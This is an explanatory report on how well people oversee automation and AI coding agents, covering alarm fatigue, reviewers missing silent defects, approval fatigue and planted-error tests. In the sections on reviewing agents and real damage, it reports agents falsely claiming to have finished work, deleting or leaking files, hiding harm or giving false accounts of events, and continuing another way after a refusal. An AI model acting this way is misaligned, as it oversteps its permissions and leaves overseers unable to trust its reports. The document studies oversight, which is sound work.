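Hospitals have a severe version of the false-alarm problem. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) is a study of 36 nurses filmed for 210 hours at a children's hospital. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the general ward required no action. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, the median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. Nurses took longer when the same patient had set off more unnecessary alarms in the previous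 two hours. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were, so alarm fatigue may be only part of the explanation.

About 76% of the intensive-care alarms described the patient's condition correctly, but only 13% required action. A fraud agent could fail in the same way by flagging claims that are unusual but honest.

Nurses can be slow to respond to alarms overall and still answer the most urgent ones quickly. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* summarizes a later study by Bonafide's group in which nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of a shift.

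Air traffic control is a counterexample. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 497 warnings from five control centres that aircraft were about to come too close. Of these, 47% were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings were no more likely to miss true ones or respond to them late, although five centres are too few to rule out a modest effect. Unlike a nurse outside the room, who had to go and look, controllers were already watching the aircraft and often acted before the warning came. Together with Manzey's experiments, this suggests that people tolerate false alarms much better when they can check them quickly.

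### Where the 70% threshold comes from

Researchers often say that an aid less than about 70% or 75% reliable is worse than no aid. The figure comes from a 2007 synthesis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how Wickens and Dixon estimated it.

Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference could be chance. A few comparisons got 2 or −2 because a study had tested several levels of reliability. They then fitted a straight line to predict the score from the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63%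 to 77%.

Scoring by statistical significance is crude, because a large study can detect a trivial difference and a small one can miss an important difference. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with the size of each effect, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line was

*d* = 7.11*r* − 4.64,

where *r* is reliability and *d* is the benefit of the aid in standard deviations. It crosses zero at 65%, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%, and reliability explains only about a quarter of the variation in benefit.

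The threshold also depends on only nine comparisons in which people did worse with the aid, all from two studies by one research group with very similar tasks. Without those studies, there would be no crossing point to estimate. In both, people were doing other tasks at the same time. In the 19 comparisons where people did only the aided task, they always did better with the aid, even at 67% reliability. Zhang and colleagues tested an aid that was right only half the time, and it slowed people down without significantly changing their accuracy. If there is a threshold near 70%, it probably applies mainly to people who are too busy to ignore bad advice efficiently.

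The figure is even less informative about language models and agents. Most of the studies tested aids that detected something, such as a fault or another aircraft, and counted it as a success when the aid correctly stayed silent. Rein and colleagues found that the aviation agency's system for predicting conflicts between aircraft passed the threshold when they counted all its correct silences, and failed when they counted none. An agent that writes a program has no comparable silences. Wickens and Dixon also chose only studies in which people had access to all the information the aid used, while someone who asks an agent to read 300 documents may never look at them.

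A bigger problem is that the break-even point depends on what right and wrong answers are worth. By the earlier rule, advice helps if its error rate is below *g*/(*g* + *l*), where *g* is the gain from right advice and *l* the loss from wrong advice. A threshold of 70% reliability therefore implies wrong advice does about 2.3 times as much harm as right advice does good, and that ratio need not hold elsewhere. A coding agent that saves an hour when it is right and wastes ten minutes when its code fails a test is worth using even if it is right only 15% of the time. An agent that saves 5 dollars on each correct payment and loses 400 on each wrong one has to be right almost 99% of the time if nobody checks it.

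### Relying on good advice too little

People rely more on better aids, but not as much as they should. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarizes research on diagnostic aids in which the gap between actual and optimal reliance grew as the aids improved. It also describes an earlier experiment in which students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions. An aid recommended which way to turn and was right 87% of the time, but students followed it only 71% of the time.

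If the students could not tell when the aid was wrong, they should have followed it every time. With two directions to choose from, someone who follows 71% of the recommendations at random will be right about 66% of the time. The students did not choose at random. They followed 89% of the recommendations to turn right, as the usual rule for ships suggests, and only 63% of those to turn left. But rejecting the aid made collisions more likely on average, and the ships passed more than twice as far apart when students followed it.

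Asking people whether they trust a product is a poor way to find such gaps. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people who reported more trust were not significantly more likely to rely on automation. When the automation's reliability changed, trust changed more than twice as much as reliance did. A company should therefore judge whether approvers are using an agent by what they do with its recommendations.

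Experts can also give good advice too little weight. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring of Purdue University describes two experiments on AI systems that estimate probabilities. In one, fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of how likely a statement was to be true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse with its help than it did alone, mainly because they overestimated how good their own information was. In the other, radiologists judged their own information about correctly but gave too little weight to the AI's, which Moehring calls *AI neglect*. The AI was more accurate than about three quarters of the more than 225 radiologists, but access to it did not improve their average accuracy.

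The average hid opposite effects, with radiologists becoming more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Moehring attributes the drop in accuracy partly to double counting. Suppose pneumonia is initially as likely as not, and the same shadow on an X-ray leads both the radiologist and the AI to put the odds at two to one. The combined odds should stay near two to one, because both judgements rest on the same evidence. A radiologist who treats the judgements as independent will multiply the odds and get four to one. So people can give an AI too little weight overall and still be falsely reassured when it agrees with them.

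Moehring's experiments used systems that classify cases, for which researchers can calculate how someone should combine the probabilities. He points out that generative AI has no such natural benchmark. A simpler test is whether people do at least as well with a model as the model does alone. The doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues failed this test, scoring well below the model alone.

Apparent under-reliance can also be harmless. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, people who saw GPT-5-mini's suggestions often answered incorrectly when the model was right, but they also corrected some of its errors. Overall, both they and the model answered about 38% of the test questions correctly. Anthropic's "deployment overhang" is weaker evidence that people underuse capable agents, because giving the agents more independence might not have produced better work.

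### Telling harmful disuse from sensible refusal

Whether refusing a product is harmful depends on what the person does instead. Suppose that settling a claim by hand costs 20 dollars of an approver's time and goes wrong 3% of the time. With the agent, a check costs 5 dollars and catches 60% of errors, and any wrong decision that gets through costs 400 dollars. If the agent is wrong on 1% of simple claims and 21% of complicated ones, the average costs per claim are:

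| Type of claim | Settled by hand | Agent with a check |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 32 dollars | 6.60 dollars |
| Complicated | 32 dollars | 38.60 dollars |

An approver who stops using the agent altogether wastes about 25 dollars on each simple claim and saves nearly 7 dollars on each complicated one, so telling that approver to use the agent for everything would be the wrong remedy. The result would change if people made many more mistakes on complicated claims, so the company needs to measure human errors as well as the agent's.

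This comparison needs the agent's error rate on the refused claims, not its average error rate, because approvers may refuse it on exactly the claims it handles badly. To measure this, the agent can decide the refused claims without its decisions taking effect. An expert can then judge a random sample without knowing whether the agent or the approver made each decision. If the agent was usually right and the approver was not, the refusals did harm. The recruiters who rejected about 15% of an almost perfect algorithm's recommendations would have done badly on this test.

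Selective refusal is a good sign, but it is not conclusive. Nurses who respond quickly to an alarm for a lethal heart rhythm and leave a routine alarm for later are using what they know about the alarms. The students in the ship experiment were also selective, rejecting left turns more often than right ones, but they brought their ships closer together. Falling use is even harder to interpret, since people may stop using a tool because it is slow or because their work has changed.

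Knowing who bears the consequences of a mistake also helps predict when people will stop using the product. If a manager blames approvers for every bad payment but gives them no credit for quick ones, settling claims by hand may be safest for them but expensive for the insurer. Evidence that the agent is reliable will not change that choice while approvers take the blame for its errors.

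## What people reviewing AI agents catch and miss

The pilots, radiologists and recruiters in most of these experiments judged one gauge, scan or recommendation at a time. But an agent may take hundreds of steps before it stops, and the person overseeing it usually sees only a summary the agent wrote, a list of changes (a *diff*) or a request for permission to take the next step.

Summaries, diffs and permission requests can all look fine when the agent's work is not. A summary may be wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. A diff shows the code an agent wrote but not what it did along the way, such as opening a file of passwords. A permission request shows a command but not its effects. For example, *Don't Let AI Agents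 YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to run a Python setup script, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also points out that people use the agent to get their own work done while judging steps that arrive faster than anyone can read them. In the flight simulators, competing work of this kind was the best-supported predictor of poor monitoring.

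### Programmers checking finished code

In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers working with a coding agent often missed defects that no test exposed. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with the agent. Their code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they handed it in, and the researchers told them that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

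The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct function, one with a defect that passed the checks, and one with a defect that failed them. The order varied between people, and after the first round everyone saw how their code had done.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their first-round results hardly reduced their confidence in the second round.

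How many defects people fixed depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report the state of equipment | Used the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
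| Order a waiting list | Used the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Combine duplicate tags | Treated capitals and small letters as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Each task had about 12 attempts, so the individual rates are rough, but the difference between the first and last rows is too large to dismiss. The overall catch rate of 39% is an average over six mistakes, so it depends on which ones the researchers planted. If all six had been like the missing refunds, they might have concluded that programmers catch most silent errors.

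Very few misses happened because people did not check at all. The researchers traced what each participant did, which accounts for all 43 misses:

| How the check failed | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in general terms | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

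General checks included rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. These would not necessarily expose the billing defect, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. But a charge followed by an equal refund should leave a balance of zero, so anyone who tested that would have seen the wrong total. Rereading the agent's summary of a claim is similar to rerunning the supplied example. An approver will find a misread exclusion only by looking up what the policy excludes.

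It is harder to say what would have warned a manager that someone was about to miss a defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. But fixing a defect takes time, so some of the extra minutes must be a result of finding it. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost a point higher, out of five, on the one they fixed, but finding the defect may also have raised that rating. Neither participants' gaze, tracked with smart glasses, nor their heart rate, tracked with a watch, reliably distinguished hits from misses.

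Programming skill seemed to help reviewers fix silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

In the second round, people checked no more often, but they chose more relevant tests and understood the results better. They may have learned from the first round or become suspicious. One participant said that failing a task in the first round "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Real overseers seldom have such a clear reason for suspicion. Half of the code that passed the checks in this experiment was wrong, far more than anyone would accept from a product, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But some participants said the tasks felt unimportant, and programmers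 might look harder at code they will have to maintain. The catch rate in a real job could therefore be well above or below 39%, though it is probably below.

Visible failures may put people on guard for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after the task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the true rate for such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 40%. People in the two groups also got different tasks, although the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If a failure made people more careful and the effect then wore off, their catch rate should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%, so the true fall is probably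 smaller than the measured one.

### Reviewers of agents' code over seven months

Dissanayake's participants worked on six tasks in one sitting. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for shifts in how people review over a longer period, using public records from GitHub, where programmers share code and review proposed changes. They studied 11,429 reviews made between January and July 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents. Most of the code changes came from GitHub Copilot, Devin, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor.

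The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest did not change. Between the first and last tenths of people's reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%. More than half of all reviews contained only comments, with no approval or request for changes. Most of the growth in approvals came from a decline in these comment-only reviews, so it does not mean that reviewers approved code they would once have rejected.

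Yu and colleagues offer three explanations. Reviewers may have learnt from good experience that the agents deserved more trust. A growing backlog may have slowed them down and eventually led them to approve. Or they may have got used to approving and stopped looking closely, which the researchers call *habituation*.

They think habituation under a growing workload is the best explanation, because the people whose approvals rose most also cut back most on comments. This is weak evidence, since a reviewer who approves a change has less to say about it than one who wants it altered, so comments would drop even if people read every line as carefully as before. Reduced effort would also be consistent with justified trust, because a sensible reviewer puts less work into checking a product that makes fewer errors. The backlog explanation has some support too, as the median time between someone submitting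 a change and the review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. But this includes the time a change spent waiting, so it does not show how long anyone spent reading.

In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of people's. By June they approved agents' changes about ten percentage points more often, while their approval of human code had fallen, so they were not simply becoming more lenient about everything. The typical size of the agents' changes hardly altered, so easier reviews are not an obvious explanation either.

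What the study does not measure is whether the agents' code got better. All four agents received updates during the period, and their users may have learnt which tasks to give them. Almost all of the clear increase in approvals was for Copilot. For the other three agents, the change could have been chance. Here is how much the missing measure matters, with invented error rates and the assumption that every request for changes marks a real error:

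| | Error rate | Catch rate | Requests for changes | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reviews | 20% | 56% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| Later reviews, if the code improved | 10% | 56% | 5.6% | 4.4% |
| Later reviews, if checking got worse | 20% | 28% | 5.6% | 14.4% |

Requests for changes halve in both later rows, but half as many errors get through as before in one, and over 60% more do in the other. To find out which happened, experts would have to look for defects in approved changes from early and late in the period, without knowing which were which. Until then, we can conclude from the records that people review agents' code differently as they gain experience, but not that they review it worse.

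### Approving each step

Permission requests give a person the chance to stop a mistake before it does any harm, but in Anthropic's records for Claude Code, users approve 97% of these requests.

That figure alone is weak evidence, because if 97% of the commands are safe, people should approve 97% of them. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This could be because people think harder about plans than about commands, because plans are wrong more often, or because people have stronger opinions about them.

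Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a permission request known to be dangerous. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the command shown in one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

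Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that the check had let through. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, assuming neither behaved differently with the other in place. The testers refused about 5% of the commands the check missed, well below their average, so most of the few they caught were ones the check would also have stopped.

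The company was arguing for switching its customers to the automated check, and the comparison does not show how many safe commands that check would block. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, so people working on their own systems would probably refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. The decline during a session fits other researchers' findings on repeated warnings, but part of it could be because people who click quickly get through more requests.

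Developers' own accounts are less bleak, but they support the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers about seven kinds of action, including running destructive commands and reading sensitive files, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and outside services. Some of this is reasonable, since a familiar command in a test folder may not need a close look.

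Developers who review code carefully do not seem to be much more careful about the actions their agents take. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The survey is too small to rule out a moderate difference, but a company should not assume that its most thorough code reviewers also guard against harmful commands. Developers who read diffs, however, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands.

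Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after adjustment for how much and how long people had used agents. People who give agents more freedom may come across more problems, so the gap does not show that warnings make people careless. But it offers little support for relying on warnings about past incidents to make staff more careful.

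For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how people decide whether to approve an agent's requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything would defeat the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

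Reviewers' attention was selective, as it should be. About 77% looked harder at requests to write, to delete or to gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. This helps them catch commands that look dangerous or out of place, but not harmful commands that look routine. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. When the agent did more than it should have, a person had usually approved the action explicitly.

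Even after refusing an agent's request, a reviewer may not know whether the agent has complied. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected those refusals.

*Approval fatigue* usually means that people stop reading permission requests after seeing too many of them. Salerno and colleagues warn that a person who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry rather than expressing a preference. A tool that treats those clicks as permission for future actions will turn a lapse of attention into a standing rule. Many users have already set such rules themselves. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission requests or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions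 started with the requests turned off.

### When the damage was real

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or that could be made to do so. The way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the problem in 105 of these reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, typically by turning on what programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the agent did ask for approval, but the user could not have told from the request what the command would do. A few reports involved both.

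Someone who has turned off approval requests catches no errors in individual actions, however skilled they are. If the requests are on but uninformative, a reviewer may pay full attention and still have no way to catch the error, so training or a reminder to be careful would not help.

Where the study's reports made clear what the agent did after causing harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account of events in another 11%. Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of cases, but this figure may overstate how often this happens, because people only report damage they have noticed, and a file that an agent quietly altered may never be reported. Noticing was often too late to undo all the damage, since about 40% of the losses could not be fully reversed.

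As with the invented court cases, nobody counts the times when nothing went wrong, so these reports cannot show how risky it is to let an agent work without approval. Anthropic tried to compare manual approval with the automated check, using sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The two groups of users may have been doing different work, and the flagging may have been more sensitive for one group than the other. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that asking a person each time is the safe choice.

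### Whether agents push people out of oversight

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that tiresome requests are only part of the problem. People who delegate their work get less practice at it, so they become worse at judging the result, which the paper sums up as "oversight degrades the overseer". It also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to approve, which makes the next user's review harder.

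The evidence for these claims is uneven, and the feedback loop is so far a hypothesis. The evidence is strongest for fatigue, and comes from Anthropic's testers and from developers who told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful. The loss of skill is plausible, and one regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". But some of the research the paper cites, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, concerns quite different work. In Dissanayake's experiment, people who often delegated work to agents caught no fewer silent defects than people who seldom delegated. However, the experiment had 36 participants, so it could easily have missed an effect, and it did not follow anyone for long enough to see skills fade.

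Anthropic is more optimistic. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer steps but interrupt more, which Anthropic interprets as a change in how they oversee the agent rather than a reduction in oversight. The company's internal data offers some support for this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times people intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

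The optimists are probably right that people can stop approving individual commands, as long as a better check replaces those approvals. If people refuse only about one dangerous command in seven, ending the approvals removes little protection. An experienced user who lets an agent run and then studies the result may well catch more problems than a new user who clicks "allow" 60 times.

It is less clear that interruptions are that better check. Experienced users interrupt more often per turn than new users, but less than twice as often, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often. A turn may contain more work when the agent does not have to stop for approval. If experienced users' turns were twice as long, they would interrupt slightly less often per minute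 of the agent's work. New users can also correct the agent by refusing a request for approval, which does not count as an interruption.

Why people interrupt an agent matters more than how often they do it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers gave a misunderstood task or a wrong direction as a reason for stepping in, but only 34% mentioned a risky command. People evidently notice when an agent is doing the wrong job, but they have no such cue when it makes a silent error. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at the requests they still received, and the survey found no sign that they made up for it with other safeguards.

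Human involvement also seems to decrease as the work gets harder. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions agents took on the simplest tasks through its API, and in 67% on complex ones. Some of the missing checks may happen later in customers' own systems, where Anthropic cannot see them. Claude Code does, however, stop to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps only when an agent's uncertainty is a good guide to its mistakes, and in tests by Rabanser and colleagues it often was not.

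People seem to be moving away from reviewing individual steps, often for good reasons, so the final review has to catch more. An approver who no longer watches each of the seven insurance agents needs to be good at judging the finished claim. Ordinary usage records will not show whether the approver is good at this. Anthropic could count the dangerous commands its testers approved only because it knew where those commands were.

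## Measuring and rewarding checking with planted errors

Anthropic inserted dangerous commands itself and learned how many its testers would approve. Any company can test its overseers in a similar way with *planted errors*, mistakes it deliberately puts into their work. Many airports do this with baggage screeners. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests that companies periodically insert errors into AI outputs, track which ones reviewers detect and share the results anonymously with the whole team.

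### How to run the test

The company first needs a collection of realistic errors. Yin and colleagues describe two ways to get them, reusing the AI's past mistakes and altering correct outputs. Past mistakes look natural, but there may be few of them, and they can be too easy to spot. If the company knows about them only because reviewers caught them, the collection will leave out the kinds of error that reviewers miss. Mistakes an expert found by auditing a random sample are better.

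The company mixes the planted errors into the normal queue at random, in the same format as everything else and at all times of day. Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, but not which outputs contain them. Rejecting an output with a planted error counts as a catch only if the reviewer found that error. For example, an approver who sends back a claim because of a blurry receipt has not caught a misread exclusion. The company also has to record how often reviewers reject correct outputs, by having an expert judge a sample of the rejections.

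Finally, when a reviewer misses a planted error, the company must remove it before it does harm. For example, an insurer could hold every payment until software has checked it against a hidden list of planted errors. It should then send the original claim through normal review, because the agent's real decision may also have been wrong. If a company can't reliably stop a missed error, for example because commands run as soon as someone approves them, it should run the test on a copy of the system.

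Suppose an approver catches 36 of 60 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 71%. If 2% of the agent's decisions are wrong, an expert would have to recheck about 3,000 of them to find 60 natural errors. If errors are planted in 2% of claims, an approver who handles 200 claims a day will see 60 planted errors in 15 working days. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take about 370 planted errors, so measuring a whole team is often more practical than measuring one person.

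The result also depends on which errors the company plants. Suppose the approver caught 12 of 30 misread exclusions and 24 of 30 wrong sums, or 60% of all 60 planted errors. If misread exclusions make up 80% of the agent's real errors, the approver's catch rate on real errors is probably closer to 48% than 60%.

### Why the catch rate is not enough

Someone who rejected every output would catch every planted error. Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to distinguish skill from a readiness to reject. It assumes that each output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, and that wrong outputs look more suspicious on average than correct ones. *Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer can tell the two apart. The *response criterion* is how suspicious an output has to look before the reviewer rejects it.

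If *H* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects and *F* the share of correct ones, the usual measures are

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) for sensitivity, and

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] for the criterion.

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(60%) is 0.25 and *z*(2%) is −2.05. A higher *c* means that the reviewer needs more evidence before rejecting something. Here are three imaginary approvers:

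| Approver | Wrong decisions rejected | Correct decisions rejected | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2% | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| B | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| C | 80% | 2% | 2.90 | 0.61 |

B and C catch the same share of errors, but C is much better at telling correct claims from incorrect ones, while B mostly rejects more claims. At an error rate of 2%, B catches four more errors than A in every 1,000 claims and wrongly rejects about 78 more correct ones. If an error costs 400 dollars and settling a rejected claim by hand costs 20 dollars, catching the additional errors saves 1,600 dollars, but the additional rejections cost nearly as much. Training might make A perform like C, but telling A to be more suspicious would probably make A perform like B.

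The formula for *d*′ assumes that correct and wrong outputs vary equally in how suspicious they look. That is often unrealistic, because some errors are glaring and others almost invisible. *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, an experiment with airport screeners, found that a measure called *d*ₐ was more valid for their work, and Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, cite other studies that point the same way. Its formula is

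*d*ₐ = √(2/(1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(*H*) − *s* × *z*(*F*)],

where *s* is the spread of correct outputs divided by the spread of wrong ones, about 0.6 in baggage screening. With that value, A scores 1.80 and B scores 1.95, so B now looks slightly more skilled than A. C is still clearly the best, at 2.51. Nobody has established the right value of *s* for insurance claims or code, so a manager shouldn't read much into small differences in sensitivity between people who reject very different numbers of outputs.

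### What airports have learned

Airport security systems plant errors through *threat image projection*, which occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag while a screener is looking at it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million planted threats and 728 screeners. The system added threats to 2.9% of bags. When a screener pressed the button to report a threat, the system immediately showed whether it was fake. If it was, the screener had to inspect the bag again without the fake threat.

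The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted threats also did better in these tests, with nearly 50% higher odds of passing for each standard deviation increase in their planted-threat score. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the planted ones. Scores on planted threats therefore helped identify the better screeners, but overstated how well screeners detected real items.

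The most obvious explanation is that fake threats look fake. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested this by showing 83 screeners 600 such images, with and without the threats. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the things around it, which made it easier to spot. But the paper estimates that without this flaw, screeners would still have missed only 12.8% of threats, up from 11.7%. The contents of the bag mattered more, as the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower when bags and trays with little in them were left out. Similarly, an insurer could plant errors that look natural but are too easy to find, because they are in short, tidy claims when real errors tend to be in long, messy ones.

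People may also learn to recognize planted errors. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught more planted threats as the years went by. They may have become more skilled, but they may also have remembered the images, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year. An approver who sees the same water-damaged carpet twice will know it was planted, so the insurer needs to keep retiring old planted errors.

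Reviewers could also ask an AI to find the errors for them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem in job tests that allow an AI assistant. It recommends first measuring how often the AI passes each question by itself, which it calls the *AI floor*. An insurer could do this by giving its planted errors to a chatbot. If the chatbot finds 30% of them and an approver using it finds 60%, by the paper's formula each planted error gives the insurer only half as much information (1 − 0.3/0.6) about the approver's own skill. This doesn't matter if the insurer only wants to know how well the approver and the chatbot check claims together.

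An insurer can check whether approvers catch real errors as often as planted ones, much as the airport did with covert tests. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time and approvers catch 60% of its errors, about 0.8% of finished claims should still be wrong. If an audit of finished claims finds 1.2%, approvers are catching only about 40%. The insurer would have to audit several thousand claims to tell those two figures apart, but it can spread the audit over months and across the whole team.

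Comparing individual reviewers takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues judge a score by its *reliability*, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression. They recommend at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 planted threats per screener, which is more than ten weeks of work at four a day. Scores became less informative as the average catch rate approached 90%, because there was little room left for people to differ.

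### Whether planted errors improve detection

Airports use planted threats partly to keep screeners alert, since people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The airport records cannot show whether this works, because all the screeners saw planted threats and there was no comparison group.

Laboratory experiments can make that comparison. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among L shapes, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with a planted T, and telling the students afterwards where it was, improved their detection of the other Ts. In the next experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, people got better at finding Ts but not Os, and vice versa.

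In a third experiment, which tracked people's eye movements, planting targets (80% one letter and 20% the other) raised the share of ordinary targets people found from 68.0% to 75.6%. People looked sooner at shapes that resembled the letter planted more often, so they were less likely to miss a target by never looking at it. They did not look at more items before giving up. A final experiment suggests that the benefit comes from making targets seem more common, not just from the feedback.

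False alarms did not increase in these experiments, so Becker and colleagues conclude that people had become better at finding targets, not just more willing to report them. They are probably right, given the eye movements, but false alarms were so rare that an increase would have been easy to miss. A change in criterion large enough to explain the whole improvement in the third experiment would have raised a false alarm rate of 1% to only about 1.8%.

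*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) had a less encouraging result. It tested whether one reader with planted targets could replace the two who independently read each mammogram in the Australian state of Victoria. Volunteers searched for blurred discs that stood in for tumours and appeared in 4% of the images. Adding planted targets raised the share of images with a disc to 44%. Compared with double reading, single readers with planted targets found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell images with a target from images without one, was about the same. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial, but their experiments had only about 14 initial readers each, so they could have missed a modest gain. They also describe two studies, one of professional baggage screeners and one of professional cervical cancer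 screeners, in which short bursts of frequent targets did improve sensitivity. The effects of such a burst fade after a few dozen images.

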